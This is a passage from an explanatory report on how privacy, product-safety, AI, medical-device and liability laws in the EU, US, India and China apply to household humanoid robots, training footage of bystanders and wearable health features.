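The company therefore needs its own legal basis for using footage of the visitor. Asking every bystander for consent is rarely practical, so the company would probably rely on "legitimate interests". This requires a lawful purpose, a real need for the data, and a check that the bystander's interests don't outweigh the company's. A maker can easily argue that its robot has to see people to avoid hitting them, but it is harder to argue that the maker has to keep the video to train the next model.

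The company also has to tell people that it is recording them, and a recent case concerned when it must do so. Mondaq's *New CJEU decision on body worn cameras and the duty to inform* reports that in December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice treated footage from body cameras worn by Stockholm ticket inspectors as data collected directly from the people filmed. Under the GDPR, those people then have to receive the information at the time of recording. The transport operator had argued that passengers had not actively provided any data, so the looser rules for data obtained indirectly should apply. Those rules often give a company up to a month to inform people.

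A robot's camera resembles an inspector's, so its maker should expect the same rule to apply. For fixed cameras, EU regulators accept a short notice on a sign if the details are available elsewhere. Erin Relford, a privacy engineer at Google, recommends a similar approach for robots in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. She suggests notices at the entrances to places where robots work, and lights or sounds that show when cameras and microphones are on. Signs could work in a café, but few people will put one up at home.

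Regulators have so far paid more attention to smart glasses than to robots. *G7 DPAs compendium of approaches on smart glasses* (CNIL, 2026) calls the devices a priority for the G7's privacy authorities. *EU privacy regulators eye common approach to risks of AI-enabled smart glasses* (Brandstätter and Howse, August 2026) reported that EU regulators were preparing a statement on safeguards for the people these devices record.

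### Three other approaches to recording

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to get a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face or hand geometry. People can sue without waiting for a regulator, for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless. Since August 2024, a person scanned repeatedly by the same method can recover damages only once. Negligently scanning 10,000 residents without a release could still cost a company $10 million.

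The law's mention of hands might matter for robot training, since developers use software to track people's hands in video. However, photographs alone don't count as scans, and in 2024 a federal appeals court decided that the law doesn't cover face scans that cannot identify anyone. A developer could argue that its hand data records movement, not identity, but the earlier study that identified virtual-reality players from their movements weakens that argument.

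India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires consent to be free, specific, informed and as easy to withdraw as to give. The main duties did not yet apply when the garment workers and market vendors wore cameras in 2026, or when the IT ministry opened its inquiry into Human Archive. The Act also lets employers use some data "for the purposes of employment" without consent. A factory might rely on this to film its staff, but selling the footage to a robotics company is hard to describe as an employment purpose.

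The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, mainly benefits device owners, who can obtain the data their connected products generate and pass it to someone else, such as a repairer. After an accident, a robot's owner could request its movement logs. The right to video is less certain because the law's preamble excludes content that a user records. The law gives visitors no rights because they do not count as users.

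### Watches at work and watches as medical devices

In February 2025 the AI Act banned systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines from that month, the exception does not cover general monitoring of stress at work, such as through staff watches, even if the employer's aim is to protect health. It also does not cover systems for detecting burnout.

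The ban applies to inferring emotions, so it would not cover the pregnancy detector imagined earlier. The GDPR's stricter rules on health data would apply instead. These usually require explicit consent, and European regulators doubt that employees can freely give consent to their employer.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a watch feature is a medical device largely by what the company claims it is for. Under a policy from 2016, the agency does not review low-risk products that promote general wellness. A feature that suggests a more regular bedtime can therefore go on sale without the FDA checking its accuracy. A feature that warns of possible high blood pressure counts as a medical device, even if both use the same model.

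In July 2025 the FDA warned the wearables company Whoop that its blood-pressure feature was an unauthorised medical device. In January 2026 the agency revised its policy to allow some non-invasive estimates of blood pressure and similar measures as wellness features, provided that companies don't offer them for diagnosis. This makes it easier to sell useful features, but wearers may still treat the estimates as a diagnosis.

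### When a robot counts as a machine

The main EU safety law for robots will be the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces a directive from 2006. A manufacturer must assess the risks of a machine, including foreseeable misuse, and reduce them by design before relying on warnings. The manufacturer must also keep a self-evolving machine within a "defined task and movement space". The machine must remain safe if its network connection fails, which matters for a robot with a remote operator.

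Some of the rules suit balancing robots poorly. After a normal stop, the machine must cut power to its motors, which could make a humanoid fall. But the regulation allows a stop that leaves the power on if the machine monitors and maintains the stopped state, and an emergency stop may trigger protective movements. A humanoid that kneels before switching off could therefore comply if its maker can show that it kneels reliably.

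This law may not cover home humanoids. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. A robot vacuum cleaner fits that description, but nobody has settled whether a walking robot that lifts pans does. If it does, its maker would follow more general electrical, radio and consumer-safety rules, without the specific requirements for self-evolving machines. The same model could then face stricter rules in a hotel laundry than in the kitchen of a family with children and no safety officer.

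Technical standards fill in details that laws leave out. ISO 10218, updated in 2025, covers industrial robots, while ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers robots that assist people outside factories. Work began in 2025 on ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. Its scope excludes household humanoids, which is another reason they lack an obvious standard. Following these standards is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, but in the EU a product that follows an officially listed standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers.

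Standards for AI in machinery are late. In April 2026, officials and industry representatives at the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) discussed a review of about 670 existing standards. According to the draft minutes, guidance on AI was still pending nine months before the EU's Machinery Regulation was due to apply. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that manufacturers must meet the regulation's safety requirements whether or not a listed standard exists.

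### What the AI Act adds for robots

Until July 2026, a robot with a learned safety system faced two overlapping sets of rules, one for machinery and one for high-risk AI. The Omnibus removed most of the overlap by moving machinery out of the AI Act's main regime. The Commission must now copy the relevant duties into the Machinery Regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* lists these duties, including the Act's requirements on training data, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

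The AI Act's requirements on training data may prove the most important addition, because no other rule described here comes as close to addressing what a robot has learned. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for errors, gaps and bias, and record how they collected it. But these duties need not apply to machinery until August 2028, about 18 months after the rest of the Machinery Regulation.

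They will also cover only high-risk AI. European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that functions that only assist users or improve performance will not automatically count as high-risk if a failure would not endanger anyone. A policy that folds towels might therefore not count. But a failure could endanger a toddler beside the robot, and the developer may have no way of knowing whether one is there. Draft Commission guidelines from May 2026, which Ahmadi and Haas (2026) summarise, are meant to help companies classify such systems, but they predate the Omnibus.

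A separate part of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 apply this requirement mainly to very large models that generate language, images or video. A robot policy that outputs only joint movements would probably be exempt, though the image-and-text model inside it might not be. A world-action model is harder to classify because it also generates video.

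### Approving a product that keeps changing

Safety approval traditionally applies to a design. An inspector examines one example, and the manufacturer promises to build the rest the same way. A robot that receives a new control policy every month stops matching the inspected example after the first update.

Under the Machinery Regulation, a change to a machine after sale is a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires additional protective measures of certain kinds. A company plans its own monthly updates, so they will normally not count, however much they change the robot's behaviour. Instead, the manufacturer has to consider the machine's foreseeable evolution in its original risk assessment. It is unrealistic to expect a complete list of future behaviour for a policy like π0.7, which folded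 shirts on robot arms that had never folded them in its training data.

Outside inspectors will assess only part of the robot. The regulation requires independent assessment of machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour that perform safety functions, such as a learned program that detects people and stops the arm. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), guidance from the inspectors' association, limits the assessment to those embedded systems. The policy that controls where the robot puts the knife can go unexamined if a conventional controller handles safety. It is also unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a model that the company retrains at its headquarters and then sends to its robots.

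This narrow focus makes some sense, because tests of a separate safety system can stay valid when the policy changes. Certificates for the inspected systems last up to five years, and a robot whose policy is updated monthly would receive 60 versions in five years.

The regulation requires manufacturers to enable a log of safety-software versions that goes back five years and a one-year record of safety-related decisions by software. Authorities can request both to check that the machine complies, but an injured visitor cannot use this provision to see them. The record of safety decisions also might not show why the policy made the robot reach for a glass.

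In 2022, Congress gave the FDA power to approve a plan for future changes to a medical device along with the device. Under guidance from December 2024, a company describes which parts of a model it intends to retrain, how it will test each version, and what results would stop a release. A watch company could then update its detector for irregular heartbeats without a new application, as long as it stayed within the plan. A robot maker could make a similar commitment, for example to rerun 3,000 chores before each release and withhold any version that caused more collisions. Such plans work best for a device with one measurable job, and a fixed list of tests would miss many of the hundreds of jobs a household robot does.

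UN Regulation 156 already requires carmakers to have a system for managing software updates and to check whether an update affects anything that regulators approved. Perlo and colleagues also mention that Chinese officials introduced rules on remote updates to automated cars, partly because an update can conceal a defect.

For AI systems that remain directly under the AI Act, the Omnibus exempts some existing products. If a company has sold at least one unit of a system before the new rules start, it can keep selling identical units without meeting those rules. Any significant change to the design ends the exemption. This spares companies from redesigning old products, but a company might also postpone a useful safety update to avoid the extra duties.

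### Reporting accidents

American regulators know far more about crashes of automated cars than about accidents with household robots. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and it publishes much of this information. Under a June 2025 revision, companies have five days to report the most serious crashes.

No equivalent order covers household robots. They come under the general duty in the Consumer Product Safety Act, which starts from a suspected defect.

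| | Automated cars | Household robots |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | A crash that meets set criteria | Information suggesting a dangerous defect or an unreasonable risk of serious injury |
| Deadline | Five days for the most serious | 24 hours after obtaining the information |
| Who decides whether it counts | Mostly the order's criteria | Initially the company |
| Public access | The regulator publishes crash data | The law restricts what the regulator can release about a named company |

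The 24-hour deadline, though it looks stricter, applies only after the company concludes that its product may have a defect, and a single strange movement by a learned policy might not look like a defect. In the earlier example, 10,000 robots together make a dangerous mistake five times a day. If one in 100 of those mistakes injured somebody, there would be about 18 injuries a year, scattered across the country. The company would have to report each injury under a rule like the one for cars, but under the defect rule it might dismiss the first few as bad luck or misuse.

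Even the car order does not require companies to report the miles they drive. Researchers could calculate Waymo's crash rate because the company published its mileage. A reporting rule for robots should therefore require companies to report hours of use. The rule would also be more useful if it covered near misses, such as a robot swinging a pan through the place where a child had just been standing, because serious injuries are likely to be rare at first.

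Reporting duties are stronger for accidents in factories than for those in homes. American employers must report a worker's death within eight hours and a hospital admission within 24, whatever the cause. Since December 2024, makers of consumer products in the EU have had to report accidents that cause death or serious harm. But the accident data used in the Commission's current study of dangerous machinery comes mainly from workplaces. According to the expert group's minutes, officials tried to add a database that includes injuries at home, but its structure was incompatible.

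That omission could delay action on household robots because the Commission uses accident data to decide which machines need independent assessment. EU countries supply this data every five years, and the next set is due by July 2030.

### Paying for the damage

Perlo and colleagues ask who should pay when a robot injures someone: the person who gave the instruction, the software developer or the manufacturer. The EU answered much of this question in its 2024 Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers responsible for defects that arise from updates or continued learning under their control. A court can presume that a product was defective if this seems likely and the case is excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons.

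The directive applies only to products that go on sale after that date. It covers injury and damaged property, so a visitor who objects to being filmed would have to claim compensation under the GDPR. It contains little on a remote operator's own responsibility, although a manufacturer would find it hard to blame an employee it had put in control.

Rules like those for other vehicles could fill that gap. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to take responsibility for each self-driving system, and EU law requires a remote pilot to be responsible for every drone flight. Perlo and colleagues consider the British approach a useful model for robots, but warn that it would be harder to introduce for a robot that cares for someone at home than it was for cars, which already had licensing and insurance.

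### China's proposal

On 2 December 2026 China's industry ministry announced plans for a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots. Global Times (2026) reports that companies would have to get informed consent for data collection, encrypt stored biometric data, delete data within set periods, and erase all data from a robot when it is scrapped. Robots would need automatic safeguards in private settings and a tamper-proof unique identifier.

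Much of the proposal concerns relationships. Robots would not be allowed to encourage emotional dependence, would have to identify themselves as robots whenever they were switched on, and would need explicit permission before intimate contact. According to HeadTopics' *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots*, the manufacturers Unitree, AgiBot and UBTech helped draft the proposal. Their involvement could make the rules more practical, but it also gives them a chance to favour requirements they already meet.

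The identifiers build on an existing scheme, under which more than 28,000 robots had lifetime codes by May 2026, according to Global Times' *‘ID cards’ for humanoid robots to strengthen domestic industry*. An investigator could use such a code to link an accident to a particular robot and its maintenance history. The code could also link recordings to the household that owns the robot, so access to the register would need limits.

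The proposal is at an early stage. It is unclear from the reports whether a visitor's consent would count separately from the owner's, or whether deletion would affect models already trained on the data. Requiring a robot to identify itself as a robot could mislead people when a remote operator is in control, unless the robot must also show that a person is watching. If the ministry settles these points, the standard could have a large effect, since officials expect China to produce more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026.

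### Robot data and national security

American politicians worry about where Chinese-made robots send their data. In May 2025 members of a House committee asked the government to investigate Unitree over alleged links to China's military. That September the security researcher Víctor Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues reported that a Unitree G1 humanoid sent data about its condition to remote servers every five minutes without telling its user. A robot with cameras could map a laboratory or a military office in much more detail than a phone in someone's pocket.

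Control is the more serious risk. A company that can update a robot can change how it moves, and a weakness in the update system could let someone else do the same. The United States has already acted on this argument for cars, adopting a rule in January 2025 against Chinese and Russian software in connected vehicles, starting with the 2027 model year.

The case for applying a similar ban to robots is weaker if the aim is only to protect data. Anyone, including people in China, can download the BitRobot collection, which was recorded with Unitree robots in Southeast Asian homes. American companies also sell footage of people at work, and buyers can pass it on. Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has restricted bulk transfers of sensitive personal data to China, regardless of who made the device that recorded it. The rule counts the way a person walks as a biometric identifier,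 so it could cover some footage used to train robots. Restrictions on data therefore seem a better way to regulate the market in recordings, while restrictions on hardware and updates make more sense for military bases and power stations.

From 29 December 2026, China will require licences to export certain legged robots, joints and software. Its commerce ministry cites possible military uses such as reconnaissance. American laboratories that rely on inexpensive Chinese robots could face restrictions from both the Chinese and American governments.

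### A visitor who ends up in the training data

Suppose a friend comes to dinner at a flat in Lyon, where an American company's humanoid robot is clearing the table. The robot records the friend for 30 seconds, and the company later trains its next model on the clip.

If a robot records a friend at dinner in its owner's home, the owner will probably not have broken the GDPR, because the dinner is a household activity. The robot company cannot use that exception. If the robot uploads the clip, the company has to inform the friend at the time and have a legal basis for keeping it. A line in the owner's contract about "improving our services" does neither, and a light on the robot would not be enough by itself.

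If the company collected the clip to clear the table safely, training a commercial model on it is a new purpose, and the company has to show that this purpose is compatible with the original one or find another legal basis. Blurring the friend's face would help its case, but the clip is still personal data if somebody could recognise the friend from their voice, their clothes or the owner's address.

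The friend asks the company to delete the clip. The company first has to find it, but the friend has no account and never agreed to have their face on file. If the company kept good records, the date and the owner's address would be enough to find the clip. The company can then delete it and leave it out of future training, but the current model has already learned from it.

European law is less clear about that model. In a December 2024 opinion, EU privacy regulators said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that its status depends on how likely it is that someone could extract the data. If the company trained the model unlawfully, a regulator could order corrective measures, up to deleting the model. Deletion would be a severe response to one clip, but more reasonable if the company had recorded every visitor to thousands of homes without telling them.

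If the dinner took place in Chicago, the result would depend on what the software did with the video. Storing it might not violate the Illinois law, but computing the friend's face geometry without a written release could entitle them to $1,000. The Federal Trade Commission might also act if the company had misled people. In 2021 the commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had built with users' pictures.

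A year later, the new model drops a hot pan on the same friend. In France, the new liability rules would help the friend claim compensation if the robot went on sale after those rules took effect. The friend could also ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. No rule would guarantee an explanation of which recordings led the robot to hold the pan badly, and current attribution methods might not be able to identify them.

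### Whether to write new rules

Perlo and colleagues argue that existing rules are insufficient for robots like this one. They want governments to require safety tests and certification before sale, and a public description of each model's training data, test results and intended uses. They also want robots to keep a "black box" recording of the minutes before an accident, even though this would create another store of private data. Their strongest point is that consumer laboratories that test materials and locks have little experience of judging a control policy that behaves differently in every kitchen.

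They criticized the overlap between the AI Act and the machinery rules as confusing, but the Omnibus has since removed most of it. The Machinery Regulation requires some records to be kept for a year, while the AI Act requires at least six months. They also saw this as a contradiction, but a company can satisfy both by keeping the records for a year.

The alternative is to adapt existing laws. Broad duties can cover technology that lawmakers did not foresee. In the Stockholm case, for example, a court extended the GDPR's rules on notice to body cameras without new legislation. Manufacturers also know how to work with product-safety law, and a separate law for robots could create new overlaps. Perlo and colleagues accept much of this. They too want policymakers to fill gaps instead of starting again, so the main disagreement is about how large the gaps are.

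Adapting existing law has worked reasonably well for recording and liability. It has done less for learned behaviour, because product-safety law focuses on separate safety functions, while many dangerous mistakes come from the ordinary choices of a robot's learned policy. Adaptation is also slow. The EU adopted the Machinery Regulation in 2023, but its detailed rules on AI may not apply until 2028, by which time companies plan to have tens of thousands of humanoids in homes.

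A third option is to base the rules on where and how people use a robot. The AI Act already does this by banning emotion recognition at work but not at home, and so does the FDA by separating wellness uses from diagnostic ones. Perlo and colleagues also want certification to depend on context, since a robotic toy needs different tests from a driverless limousine. This would direct the most scrutiny to places such as care homes, where people may be unable to move out of a robot's way.

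A household robot is hard to regulate because its context changes several times a day. It might wash a cup, then help a grandfather out of a chair, then carry a knife past a child. Regulators could approve abilities one at a time, so that a robot sold for cleaning could not lift people until its maker had tested it for that. The Machinery Regulation's "defined task and movement space" is a starting point, but it leaves the definition to the manufacturer, and a definition as broad as "household chores" would exclude very little.
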